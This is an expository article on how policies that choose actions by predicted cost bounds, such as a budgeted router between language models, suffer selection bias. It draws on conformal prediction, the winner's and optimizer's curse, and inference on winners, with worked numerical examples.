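# Selection bias in policies that choose actions by their predicted cost bounds

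## Cost bounds and the policies that act on them

A policy is a rule, sometimes partly random, that picks an action in each situation. Many policies must act before the action's cost is known. A common safeguard is a cost bound, a number that the true cost should exceed no more often than a stated rate, such as 5%. A miss is a case in which the true cost exceeds its bound. When a policy uses the bounds to choose actions, selection bias can make misses more frequent than the stated rate, because a search for low bounds also finds bounds that are too low. Statisticians, economists and researchers in reinforcement learning (the training of agents by trial and reward) have each encountered versions of this problem.

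### A router on a monthly budget

*Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who has 100 dollars a month for calls to large language models. Coding tasks arrive one at a time, ranging from short test fixes to difficult changes across many files. For each task, a policy called a router picks one of several models, which differ in price and in the kinds of task they solve well. The developer learns what a call cost only after it has finished.

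The charge for a model call is the prompt's length times one price plus the response's length times another. The developer knows both prices and the prompt in advance, so only the response's length is uncertain. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, *Scout Before You Route* (2026) reports that a single model's output length differs by a factor of 11 to 121 between its 10th-percentile and 90th-percentile problems.

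In *SeqRoute* (2026), a router chooses between a weak model and a strong one that costs ten times as much per token (the unit of text in which providers bill), and it maximises quality while keeping the expected total cost of a session within a budget. Qin and colleagues see a problem with budgeting for the average, because spending limits apply to actual bills. In their model, the first call that reaches or crosses the limit ends the service, and every later task goes unserved. One very long response can do that even when the average cost is well within the limit, so their router uses a cautious upper bound on the cost of each call.

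*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) gives the general form, in which a policy maps the features of a case to an action. Each action has its own potential outcome, and only one of these outcomes occurs. For the router, the features are the prompt and whatever else the developer knows before the call, and the actions are the models. The outcome of interest is the charge, which the developer observes only for the model called.

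### From past errors to a bound

Qin and colleagues divide the range of response lengths into intervals and estimate the chance that the response runs past the edge of each one. They take the lowest edge at which a cautious estimate of that chance falls below a chosen tolerance, and convert that length into a cost bound using the model's prices. The bound's reliability depends on the accuracy of the estimated chances.

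Conformal prediction asks for less. It sets bounds from past prediction errors and needs no model of how the data arise. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the version that practitioners use more often, split conformal prediction. It requires two separate stocks of past cases: one for training a predictor of cost, and another, the calibration data, which the training never touches. Suppose that the developer has run every candidate model on the same 99 past tasks and kept the bills. For any one of the models, with a failure rate α of 5%, the recipe is:

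1. Predict the cost of each of the 99 calls and subtract the prediction from the actual charge. The difference, the residual, is positive when the call cost more than predicted.
2. Sort the residuals from smallest to largest.
3. Take the residual of rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.05 this is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the 95th smallest.
4. For a new task, predict the cost and add that residual. The sum is the bound.

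If the 95th smallest residual is 6 cents and the predictor puts the new call at 8 cents, the bound is 14 cents.

The residual serves here as the nonconformity score, which measures how far an outcome lies from the model's prediction. The standard score is the absolute error, which gives an interval with two ends. The recipe keeps the residual's sign because only the upper end is useful for preventing overspending. *MAPS* (2026), a scheduler for computers that serve language models, applies the same idea to memory. Its score is positive only when the predictor has underestimated the length of a response, and the result is an upper bound on length. Another option is to divide each residual by an estimate of how widely costs spread for that kind of task, which gives a larger margin on unpredictable tasks and a smaller one on routine tasks. The guarantee holds for any score that the developer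 fixes without looking at the calibration data, but a poor score or a poor predictor produces bounds too high to be of much use.

The guarantee relies on exchangeability. Cases are exchangeable when their order carries no information, so that each of the 100 tasks (99 old and one new) is equally likely to be the new one. Tasks drawn independently from one source satisfy this, as do tasks drawn at random from a fixed pool. In a ranking of all 100 residuals, the new one, which the developer has yet to see, is therefore equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. The cost exceeds the bound exactly when the new residual is larger than the 95th smallest of the old ones, which puts it at rank 96 or above. The chance of this is 5 in 100, and ties between residuals can only lower it. With fewer than 19 calibration cases, the required rank is higher than the number of cases, and the recipe returns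 an infinite bound.

Exchangeability is a weak condition by the standards of statistics, but it can easily fail in practice. The developer may move to a harder project mid-month, or the past bills may come from an earlier router that sent the small model only easy tasks. Those bills would give little evidence of what the small model would cost on a hard task (hence the supposition that every model ran on the same 99 tasks). The guarantee in *MAPS* assumes exchangeability, but the paper describes its intended workloads as highly non-stationary.

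### What the 5% averages over

Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over which 99 tasks are in the calibration data, which new task arrives, and how much the call on that task costs. Averaging over each of these means the miss rate can differ from 5% in a situation the developer cares about.

The developer has one set of 99 calibration tasks and will use it for months. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent cases without ties, the share of future costs that a given calibration set covers follows a Beta distribution, here Beta(95, 5). Its mean is 95% and its standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points. Roughly one calibration set in forty yields a bound that misses more than 10% of future cases. The spread shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the calibration set's size, so a developer who wants more certainty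 can use a larger set. They can also run the recipe with a target miss rate below 5%.

The variation across tasks is harder to remove, because marginal coverage does not guarantee coverage within any subgroup of tasks. Suppose nine tasks in ten are short fixes and one in ten is a change across many files. A bound that misses 1% of the short fixes and 41% of the large changes has an overall miss rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%, which meets a 95% coverage guarantee. More calibration data would not help, because the guarantee applies only to the average over all tasks.

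For groups named in advance, the developer can run the recipe separately within each group, using only that group's calibration cases, and the 5% then holds within each group. Each group needs at least 19 calibration cases of its own. This approach cannot be extended to every individual task. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when features vary continuously, a method that guarantees 95% coverage at every feature value, whatever the distribution of the data, must give uninformative answers. For a one-sided bound on a cost with no upper limit, the method must return an infinite bound at least 95% of the time on every distribution with continuous features, including smooth and well-behaved ones.

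### How a policy uses the bounds

Suppose now that the developer expects 500 tasks this month, which leaves 20 cents for each, and that a new task arrives with these (invented) figures:

| Model | Predicted cost | 95th smallest residual | Cost bound | Estimated chance of solving the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 cents | 4 cents | 7 cents | 55% |
| Medium | 8 cents | 6 cents | 14 cents | 70% |
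| Large | 15 cents | 25 cents | 40 cents | 85% |

A router designed to minimize cost takes the action with the lowest bound, here the small model. Zheng and Jin study a general version of this rule. Each action comes with a prediction set, a range of outcomes that should contain the true one, and the policy takes the action whose worst outcome within its set is best. If utility is simply minus the cost, the worst outcome in each set is its upper bound, and the policy picks the action with the lowest upper bound. Safe reinforcement learning uses a closely related method called a shield, which checks an agent's candidate actions before one is taken. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares candidates by their predicted cost-to-go, the total cost still to come. A strict shield takes the candidate with the lowest prediction, while a soft one sometimes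 allows a higher-cost action. The paper's analysis includes the difference as a "selection gap".

The other common rule takes the most rewarding action whose bound is under the budget. In the table, this is the medium model. The large model would probably have been within budget, since its predicted cost is only 15 cents, but its bound is twice the budget. *Safety by Design* (2026) applies this kind of rule to contextual bandits, problems in which a learner sees some features, picks an action and observes only that action's result. Its policy chooses from a feasible set of actions, and the realised cost must stay under a known threshold with a stated probability.

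The budget rule must specify what to do when no action qualifies. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) assumes that the learner knows one safe action from the start, and treats this assumption as unavoidable because the constraint must hold from the first round. *Safety by Design* doesn't need the assumption because its model includes an action of size zero that is always safe. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the learned policy acts only while an upper bound on its cost, including the cost of switching to a prior policy, stays under the budget; otherwise the prior policy takes over permanently. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) defines a set of safe actions for each state and cost budget, and proves that the set is never empty as long as some policy can keep the future cost within that budget. A router can simply leave the task to the developer.

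Most of these methods get their cost estimates from confidence bounds or learned value functions instead of conformal prediction. That changes the assumptions behind the bound but not the selection step. Many real policies also mix the two rules. The router of Qin and colleagues scores each model by an optimistic estimate of its chance of solving the task, minus a penalty proportional to its cost bound. It calls the model with the highest score, so if two models look equally likely to succeed, it picks the one with the lower bound. The penalty rises when recent calls have cost more than their allowance.

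A learning system faces the same kind of choice between whole policies, rather than single actions, when it decides which version of its policy to run next. Each candidate update has an estimated risk, such as its average cost on past cases, and the system picks the most rewarding candidate whose estimate is under the limit. *CodeRescue* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for a coding agent whose first, cheap attempt at a task has failed. The agent can repair its code using the error message, start again with the same cheap model, or hand the task to a stronger, more expensive one. It takes the action with the highest score after subtracting λ times the action's cost, so each value of λ defines a different policy, and larger values give cheaper behaviour.

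To choose λ for a given budget, He and colleagues compute the average cost each value would have produced on n calibration cases. They then add one imaginary case at the highest possible cost and keep the smallest λ for which the average over all n + 1 cases is within the budget. With 99 cases averaging 4 cents and a maximum of 50 cents, the adjusted average is (99 × 4 + 50) / 100 = 4.46 cents. Like the "+ 1" in the split conformal rank, the extra case stands in for the new case, whose cost is unknown. The method guarantees a bound on the mean cost, which is weaker than a bound on each call. The proof uses the fact that a larger λ never makes the agent choose a more expensive action.

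Each of the three bounds in the table has a failure rate of 5%, which applies to one model on its own. If the router sent every task to the small model, the charge would exceed that model's bound on 5% of them, and likewise for the other two. Zheng and Jin point out that coverage for each action separately does not determine whether the prediction set covers the outcome of the action that the policy chooses. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, give a similar warning about cases that people single out after seeing the data. The developer pays only for the model that the router calls, and the router calls it partly because its bound was low, so the bound may not hold 95% of the time for those calls.

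## Why the lowest bound misses more often than stated

The developer wants coverage for the charge from whichever model the router chooses using the bounds, which Zheng and Jin call policy-coupled coverage. To see how this coverage can fall short, we count a bound as missing on every task where calling its model would cost more than the bound, whether or not the router calls that model.

### How selection changes the miss rate

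Suppose that the small model's bound misses on a share α of all tasks, and say that the model is selected when the router calls it. By Bayes' rule,

P(miss | selected) = α × P(selected | miss) / P(selected).

The fraction is how often the router calls the model when the model's bound is too low, divided by how often it calls the model overall. If the router calls the model on 20% of all tasks but on 60% of the tasks where the bound misses, the miss rate among actual calls is 5% × 60/20 = 15%. If the router's choice is unrelated to misses, the fraction is 1 and the rate stays at 5%. The miss rate therefore rises above 5% exactly when the router is more likely to call the model if its bound misses. Choosing the lowest bound tends to have this effect, since many bounds miss because they are unusually low.

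Jin and Ren describe the problem as a loss of exchangeability between the calibration data and the new case once one conditions on the selection. The 99 old residuals come from tasks that nobody chose for their bounds, but the new one comes from a task on which this model's bound was the lowest. That happens more often when the predictor has underestimated the cost, so the new residual is more likely than the old ones to rank near the top. The argument that gave a 5% chance of rank 96 or above therefore no longer applies.

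The bound can miss more often than stated even when there is only one model. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how coverage can fall below the nominal level among cases that someone follows up only because their predicted outcome is above a threshold. A router that calls its only model when the cost bound is under budget, and otherwise leaves the task to the developer, selects in the same way, but for low values instead of high ones.

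The identity also limits the miss rate among the selected cases to at most α / P(selected), because P(selected | miss) cannot be more than 1. With α at 5%, the bound for a model that the router calls on half of all tasks misses on at most 10% of those calls, and the bound for one that it calls on a fifth of tasks misses on at most 25%. For a model that it calls on one task in twenty or fewer, the identity doesn't rule out any miss rate up to 100%.

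Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) use the same argument in the other direction in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. If a group contains at least a share δ of all cases, bounds that miss at a rate of αδ overall miss at a rate of at most α within the group. So 99.5% coverage overall is enough for 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of cases. For a given set of calibration data, the tasks on which the small model has the lowest bound form such a group, since the bounds depend only on the task's features.

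Wider bounds are a blunt remedy, but Barber and colleagues prove that any method that protects every group of that size, without making assumptions about the data, gives intervals that are on average essentially no shorter. The developer has an easier problem, because they know the router's rule and need protection only for the groups it creates.

### The worst case for K actions

If a router chooses among K models whose bounds each miss on a share α of tasks, the chosen bound misses on at most a share K × α. This is because it can miss only on a task where at least one of the K bounds misses, and such tasks make up at most that share. With α at 5%, the limit is 15% for the developer's three models, 50% for ten models, and 100% for twenty or more.

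A simple (and contrived) case reaches the ceiling. Take 100 tasks and three models, where every call costs between 1 and 99 cents. Each model's bound is zero on a different five tasks and one dollar on the rest, so it misses on 5 tasks in 100, as stated. But the router always picks the lowest bound, so it picks a zero bound, which misses, on 15 tasks.

*Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme version. For each case, one of K prediction sets, chosen at random, is empty, and the others contain every possible outcome. Each set alone misses in 1/K of cases, but someone who always takes the smallest set gets the empty one and misses every time.

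Hegazy and colleagues call this example pathological because it depends on the sets never failing together. The router's miss rate depends on how the misses overlap. If all the bounds miss on the same tasks, the router misses on at most 5% of tasks, however it chooses. If the misses are independent, at least one bound misses on a share 1 − (1 − α)^K of tasks. For ten models that is 40%, not much better than the 50% when misses never overlap. Hegazy and colleagues also examine the independent case, using sets that are empty or full according to separate coin flips, and conclude that without further assumptions the individual sets still have to be wider.

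The Bonferroni correction, a crude repair based on this ceiling, gives each of the K bounds a failure rate of α/K. The total failure rate then cannot exceed α, whatever the selection rule. With three models, the rate for each is 1.67%, and with 99 calibration cases each bound uses the residual of rank ⌈100 × 0.9833⌉ = 99, the largest one. With ten models, the rate is 0.5%, which requires at least 199 calibration cases. With only 99, every bound would be infinite.

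### Ten models with the same mean cost

A less contrived example than the worst case gives a better idea of what to expect. Suppose that K models have the same true mean cost on every task. For each task and model, the predicted cost is the true mean plus a model error, and the actual charge is the true mean plus outcome noise. The errors and noise terms are independent standard normal variables. The model error comes from the predictor and would be the same if the prompt were repeated, while the outcome noise is drawn anew for every call.

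In this setup the residual is the noise minus the model error. Its variance is 2, so its standard deviation is 1.414. A normal variable is more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time, so the right margin is 1.645 × 1.414 = 2.33. If the developer has enough calibration data to know this margin exactly, each bound is the prediction plus 2.33, and each misses on 5% of tasks.

Since the margins are equal, the lowest bound belongs to the model with the lowest prediction. The lowest of ten standard normal errors averages −1.54, so the prediction the router acts on is on average 1.54 too low. That leaves only 0.79 of the margin to cover noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the chosen bound misses on about 25% of tasks. With 100 models, the chosen prediction is on average 2.51 too low, more than the whole margin, and the bound misses on about 56% of tasks.

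With ten models, the router calls each one on 10% of tasks. By the identity, a miss rate of 25% means that the router calls a model on 50% of the tasks where that model's bound misses (5% × 50/10 = 25%), which is five times the rate across all tasks.

Decision analysts call this disappointment the optimizer's curse, while statisticians more often call it the winner's curse. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) notes that classical intervals that ignore selection typically fall below their nominal coverage for the same reason. The router's choices don't raise the average bill here, because all the models actually cost the same. But the chosen bound misses more often than stated, which matters to a developer who has budgeted the month around it.

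The result depends heavily on the equal split between model error and outcome noise. The table gives the miss rate of the lowest bound for other splits, with the margin reset for each split so that each individual bound still misses on 5% of tasks.

| Share of residual variance due to model error | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 8% | 12% | 19% |
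| 50% | 12% | 25% | 56% |
| 100% | 14% | 40% | 99% |

With outcome noise alone, all the bounds are identical, so the router's choice is arbitrary. The noise comes after the choice, so selection doesn't change the miss rate. With model error alone, a bound misses exactly when its prediction is more than 1.645 too low. If any of the K predictions is that low, the lowest one is too, so the lowest bound holds only when all K bounds hold. This happens with probability 0.95^K, so the miss rate is 1 − 0.95^K, as with the coin flips.

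So the increase in misses depends on how much of the residual is model error that differs between the actions. An error that all the models share, as when the predictor underestimates a task's difficulty and therefore the cost of every model's response, cancels out of the comparison and behaves like outcome noise. The developer can't tell from a calibration residual how much is model error and how much is noise, because it is the sum of the two. Two routers with the same residuals, and hence the same bounds, could have miss rates of 5% and 40%. Calling the same model several times on the same prompt would give a rough idea of the split, since only the noise changes between those calls.

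The Bonferroni correction looks fairly reasonable in this example. For ten models it raises the margin from 2.33 to 3.64, and the lowest bound then misses on about 3.6% of tasks, which is somewhat more cautious than the developer asked for. When outcome noise makes up the whole residual, there is no selection bias to correct, so the same correction widens the bounds unnecessarily and lowers the miss rate to 0.5%.

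The budget rule similarly raises the miss rate in this setting. Suppose the router calls a single model only when its bound is in the lowest tenth of its range. All tasks have the same true mean cost, so a bound falls in the lowest tenth only because of model error. The calculated miss rate among these calls is about 29%, against a ceiling of 5% / 10% = 50%.

### Three ways for a bound to be too low

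In the normal example, the bounds are too low because the predictions are too low. A bound can also be too low because its margin is too narrow for the task at hand, or because the developer tuned a threshold or a policy on the same calibration data that set the bound.

Margins differ between tasks when the developer divides each residual by an estimate of the spread in costs. Selection then favours tasks and models for which that estimate is too small. To isolate this effect, suppose that the predictions are exactly right and the noise always has a standard deviation of 1, but the spread estimate is 0.5 for a random half of the tasks and 1.5 for the rest. Calibration then gives a margin of about 2.56 times the estimate. The narrow margin is 1.28, which misses 10% of the time, and the wide one is 3.84, which practically never misses, so the average miss rate is 5%. If there are several models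 with independent estimates, a router that picks the lowest bound will choose a narrow one whenever there is one. Its miss rate is 8.75% with three models and almost exactly 10% with ten. It can't exceed 10%, because that is how often narrow bounds miss.

Jin and Ren found undercoverage of this kind in predictions of how long patients stay in intensive care. They calibrated on 3,000 patients and tested on 2,000, using a score that divided each error by an estimate of the spread. When they kept only the patients whose intervals were shorter than five days, coverage could fall below the nominal level. They also looked at only the patients whose upper bound was under six days, which is close to what a budget rule does. These patients' intervals missed too often when the nominal miss rate was low. An upper bound can be low because the prediction is low or because the interval is narrow, and the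 experiment does not show how much each contributed.

With tuning, the optimism comes from the calibration data, not the predictor. Suppose ten models have identical costs and identical predictions, and each gets its margin from its own 99 residuals. The margins then differ only by chance. The model whose largest residuals happened to be the smallest has the lowest bound on every task, and on future tasks that bound misses about 9% of the time on average.

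Developers can make this mistake when they choose a predictor or a coverage level. Angelopoulos and colleagues ask readers to explain, as an exercise, why the guarantee no longer holds for someone who has two predictors and keeps the one with the smaller error on the calibration data. Hegazy and colleagues included a similar method in a comparison. It picks the predictor that does best on average on the calibration data and makes no correction, and it undercovered on synthetic data with 400 calibration cases. A developer who finds the 95% bounds too high, tries 90%, then 85%, and stops when enough calls come in under budget has used the data to choose α. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) points out that the usual guarantee is not valid for a level chosen this way.

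More calibration data of the same kind fixes the tuning problem but not the other two. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent cases, the conformal threshold converges to the true quantile of the scores as the calibration set grows. Selection can then no longer favor thresholds that are too low by chance. In the example with ten identical models, using 9,999 calibration cases per model instead of 99 would reduce the miss rate of the lowest bound from about 9% to about 5.3%. The same applies to a fixed list of candidate thresholds or policies, though a longer list needs more data.

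The normal example (25%) and the example with wrong spread estimates (10%) both assume unlimited calibration data, and in both the margin is exactly right on average over all tasks. But the predictor, or its estimate of the spread, is wrong on particular tasks in ways that the router can pick out. More calibration data would make the estimate of the average more precise but wouldn't correct these errors. A better predictor would help because it leaves less model error to select on. Calibration data that had been through the same selection as the new case would also help, because the old residuals would then have the same bias as the new one.

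### When selection does no harm

The identity implies that selection is harmless exactly when misses are as common among the selected cases as among the rest. The simplest way to meet this condition is to choose on grounds unrelated to errors in the bounds. A router that picks models purely by their estimated chance of solving the task keeps the 5% miss rate on average, provided that its errors about quality are unrelated to its errors about cost. These errors may well be related, for example if the predictor rates hard tasks as easy and so overestimates quality and underestimates cost.

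Selection is also nearly harmless when the actions' true costs differ a lot. If one of the ten models in the normal example were 5 units cheaper than the rest, it would have the lowest bound on more than 99% of tasks, and its miss rate would be about 5%. This is encouraging for routers, whose models often differ in price by a factor of ten. The lowest-bound rule seems most dangerous when many actions cost about the same, because prediction errors then determine which one is chosen.

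A more general safeguard would be a bound with 95% coverage at every combination of features. Jin and Ren observe that, with independent cases, such a bound keeps its coverage under any selection rule that uses only the features of new cases. Selection could not push the miss rate above 5%, because no type of task would exceed that rate. No method can guarantee such coverage without assumptions about the data, as the previous section explained, but a good predictor with a good estimate of the spread can come close.

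Selection can even make the bounds too cautious. In the earlier example, nine tasks in ten are short fixes, and the bound misses on 1% of short fixes and 41% of large changes. A router that calls the model only for short fixes selects 90% of tasks but only 18% of the misses, so its miss rate is 5% × 18/90 = 1%. This may be common with costs. Small tasks tend to have both low predictions and small errors, so if every task has the same margin, a router that selects low bounds will often select tasks whose margin is wider than needed. This effect counteracts the bias from low predictions, and either can be larger.

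Whether selection raises or lowers coverage can depend on the nonconformity score. In one of their experiments on drug data, Jin and Ren selected the compounds with the highest predicted activity. The prediction sets for these compounds covered the truth more often than stated with one standard score and less often with another, though the predictor and the selection rule were the same. For the compounds with the lowest predicted activity, the first score gave less coverage than stated and the second gave more.

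## Winners that disappoint, from oil leases to confidence intervals

### Bidding for oil

In 1971 Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, who worked for the oil company Arco, introduced the term "winner's curse" in a paper that tried to explain why drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico had earned the industry so little. They reckoned that the Gulf had paid less than a local credit union, excluding the years before 1950, when land was much cheaper. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Arco had once won every tract it bid on at a sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and the three men's job was to prevent a repeat.

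Companies bought these leases in sealed-bid auctions, each relying on its own estimate of a tract's value. In a passage that *On Competitive Bidding* quotes, Capen and his colleagues argue that the highest bidder tends to have overvalued the tract. A company's estimates can therefore be right on average over all the tracts it bids on and still be too high for the tracts it wins. *On Competitive Bidding* turns this hypothesis into a formal model and finds that it holds much more generally.

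Suppose a tract is worth $100 million to whichever company wins it, and the companies' estimates have independent normal errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of $20 million. The highest of five such estimates averages $123 million. If every company bids 80% of its estimate, the winner pays about $99 million on average and roughly breaks even. With ten bidders, the highest estimate averages $131 million, so the winner pays about $105 million and loses money. A company therefore has reason to bid less when it faces more rivals, although its desire for the lease may tempt it to bid more.

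Economists have argued for decades about whether oil companies made this mistake. The statistical effect doesn't depend on the answer, and it doesn't require an auction. A single decision maker who compares several options and takes the one with the most favorable estimate is selecting for optimism, just as an auction selects the most optimistic bidder.

### Unbiased estimates and the optimizer's curse

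James Smith and Robert Winkler, two decision analysts, gave the single-decision-maker version its name in their 2006 paper "The Optimizer's Curse". They assume that each option's estimated value is unbiased, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average. The estimate of the chosen option is nevertheless too high on average, and the proof takes two steps. Write V for an option's estimated value and μ for its true value. Let c be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

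V_c − μ_c ≥ V_b − μ_c ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The first inequality holds because c has the highest estimate, and the second because b has the highest true value. The right-hand side averages zero because V_b is unbiased, so the left-hand side, which is the decision maker's disappointment, averages zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that the average disappointment is zero only if the decision maker is certain to pick the best option.

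Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimates are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker should expect to be disappointed by 0.85 standard deviations. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces their figures for other numbers of options. The expected disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. In the previous section, the lowest of ten cost predictions was too low by the same 1.54.

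Equal options are close to the worst case. Smith and Winkler also tried true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, but an error in their simulation made the published results too small. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives the right ones:

| Δ, in standard deviations | Chance of picking the best option | Disappointment published in 2006 | Corrected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
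| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The correction changes the practical advice. A gap of one standard deviation between neighboring options removes about a third of the bias, not about three quarters as the 2006 figures implied. Removing three quarters takes a gap of around two standard deviations. The wrong figures are still in circulation, and Ben-Haim's notes reproduce them without the correction.

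In these examples the decision maker chooses once, while a policy chooses again in every new situation. Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), recalls a paper on such repeated choices that he published with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in 2007. Chance determines which of several strata a case belongs to, the decision maker picks whichever of two options has the better estimate for that stratum, and an analyst averages the estimates of the chosen options to value the whole plan. That average is systematically too high. Adding strata doesn't help, because the bias has the same direction in each of them. If both options are equally good everywhere, the plan looks 0.56 standard deviations better than it is, however many strata there are. Gelman stresses that the choices may be perfectly good even though the estimates that led to them shouldn't be believed.

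### Bayesian shrinkage

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates before choosing. In passages that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes, they combine a prior distribution, which describes how the true values of such options vary, with a distribution that describes how accurate the estimates are. Bayes' rule then gives each option a posterior mean, its expected true value given all the estimates. The decision maker ranks the options by posterior mean.

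With normal distributions the adjustment is simple. If true values have mean m and standard deviation τ, and an estimate V has an error with standard deviation σ, the posterior mean is

m + w × (V − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

This moves, or shrinks, every estimate toward m, and noisier estimates move further, which can change the ranking. With m = 5 and τ = 2, an estimate of 9 with σ = 1 shrinks to 8.2, while an estimate of 11 with σ = 4 shrinks to 6.2, so the option with the lower original estimate ranks first.

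Shrinkage removes the bias because the choice depends only on the estimates. Given those estimates, each posterior mean is the average true value of its option, and learning which posterior mean is highest adds no information. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* uses a similar argument to show that ranking by posterior means also leads to decisions that are at least as good on average.

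Shrinkage requires the decision maker to know how noisy the estimates are and how much the true values vary. Suppose that three options have true values with τ = 1 and estimates with σ = 1. The highest estimate averages 1.20, but the option behind it is worth 0.60 on average. Multiplying the estimate by the correct weight of one half removes this bias. An analyst who believes that τ is 3 uses a weight of 0.9, expects 1.08 on average, and is still disappointed by 0.48, so the shrinkage removes only a fifth of the bias. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, analysts usually err in this direction, because people who know little about the options tend to choose a prior that is too wide. For such cases, Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior, which shrinks the estimates toward a mixture of the prior mean and the average of the estimates themselves.

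### The false coverage rate

Shrinkage corrects a point estimate, but a developer with a hard budget also needs an interval or bound whose stated reliability still holds after selection.

Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli (2005), in "False Discovery Rate-Adjusted Multiple Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters", studied the case where researchers estimate many quantities and report intervals only for the interesting ones. They defined the false coverage rate as the expected share of selected intervals that miss the true value, counting the share as zero when the researcher selects none.

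Their adjustment raises the confidence level more when the selection is stricter. If a researcher selects R out of m quantities and wants a false coverage rate of at most q, each selected interval gets a confidence level of 1 − R × q / m. With 20 selected out of 100 and q = 5%, that level is 99%. For normal estimates, the intervals then reach 2.58 standard errors to either side instead of the usual 1.96. With a Bonferroni correction over all 100 quantities, they would reach 3.48. If the researcher selects all 100, the level stays at 95%.

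The argument for independent estimates starts with one of the m quantities and holds the other estimates fixed. If the rule selects every estimate above some cutoff, the total number selected, R, is known whenever this quantity is selected. The quantity's interval misses with probability at most R × q / m, and a miss adds 1/R to the share of misses. Its expected contribution is therefore at most q / m, and all m quantities together contribute at most q.

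The method has no advantage over Bonferroni when only one option is selected, such as the best of ten. With R = 1, the adjusted level is 1 − q / m, which is the Bonferroni level.

The false coverage rate can also be low when the reported intervals are very unreliable. For example, if a quantity's true value is zero and a researcher reports its 95% interval only when the estimate is more than 3 standard errors above zero, every reported interval lies entirely above zero and misses the true value. But the researcher reports an interval only 0.13% of the time, and occasions with no reported interval count as zero, so the false coverage rate is 0.13%. A later section covers the versions of this rate used in conformal prediction.

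### Confidence intervals for the winner

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) study the case of a single winner in *Inference on Winners*. In their standard example, a policymaker adopts whichever of several treatments did best in a randomized trial and wants a confidence interval for its true average effect.

If all K treatments are equally good and the estimates have independent normal errors, the winner's ordinary 95% interval covers the truth when the largest error is between −1.96 and 1.96 standard errors. The probability of this is 0.975^K − 0.025^K, which is 95% for two treatments, 78% for ten and 28% for fifty. Andrews and colleagues plot coverage for the same numbers of treatments while varying one treatment's lead over the rest. They also find that coverage is reasonable with two treatments but can fall substantially with ten or fifty.

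With two treatments, coverage stays at the full 95% somewhat by accident. The higher of two estimates is far too high about twice as often as a single estimate, but it is almost never far too low, and the two changes cancel. A cost bound is one-sided, so nothing offsets the extra misses. If two models are equally expensive and have the same kind of error, the lower of their 95% bounds misses 9.75% of the time.

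To restore coverage, Andrews and colleagues work out how the winner's estimate behaves given that it won. If the runner-up's estimate is x, the winner's estimate must be above x, so it follows a normal distribution with everything below x cut off. The conditional interval contains every true effect for which the observed estimate falls in the central 95% of that truncated distribution. The following intervals are for a winner with an estimate of 3 and a standard error of 1, whose ordinary interval runs from 1.04 to 4.96:

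| Runner-up's estimate | Conditional 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 to 4.96 |
| 2 | −0.93 to 4.93 |
| 2.9 | −34 to 4.05 |

When the winner is far ahead, the correction barely changes the interval. In a near tie, even a very low true effect is compatible with the result, because an option that wins only through a lucky error usually wins narrowly. The corrected interval is then valid but too wide to be informative. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) cites a result by Kivaranovic and Leeb that such intervals have infinite expected length.

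Andrews and colleagues therefore also offer a hybrid interval. The first step builds intervals wide enough to cover all the options at once, which uses up a small part of the 5% allowance for misses. The conditional calculation then considers only true effects inside the winner's wide interval. If the first step uses half a percentage point of the allowance, the hybrid interval in the last row of the table can't go below about −0.02, whereas the conditional one extends to −34. But *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out that the hybrid interval no longer has 95% coverage for each winner separately, only on average over the possible winners.

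### The San Jose job-training site

The 2023 version of *Inference on Winners* applies these methods to JOBSTART, a randomized trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites between 1985 and 1988. Twelve sites showed small and statistically insignificant effects on earnings. At the other site, the Center for Employment Training in San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. The US Department of Labor then funded a replication at 12 new sites, where participants earned $1,135 less than their control group (standard error $1,315).

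In simulations with data resembling JOBSTART's, the estimate for the winning site is too high about 85% of the time, and its ordinary 95% interval covers the truth only about 80% of the time. But on the actual JOBSTART data, the conditional and hybrid intervals are close to the ordinary one, so Andrews and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse alone can't explain the failed replication. They suggest that the San Jose center, which had also done well in a separate randomized trial, had advantages that the other sites did not copy, such as its connections with local employers.

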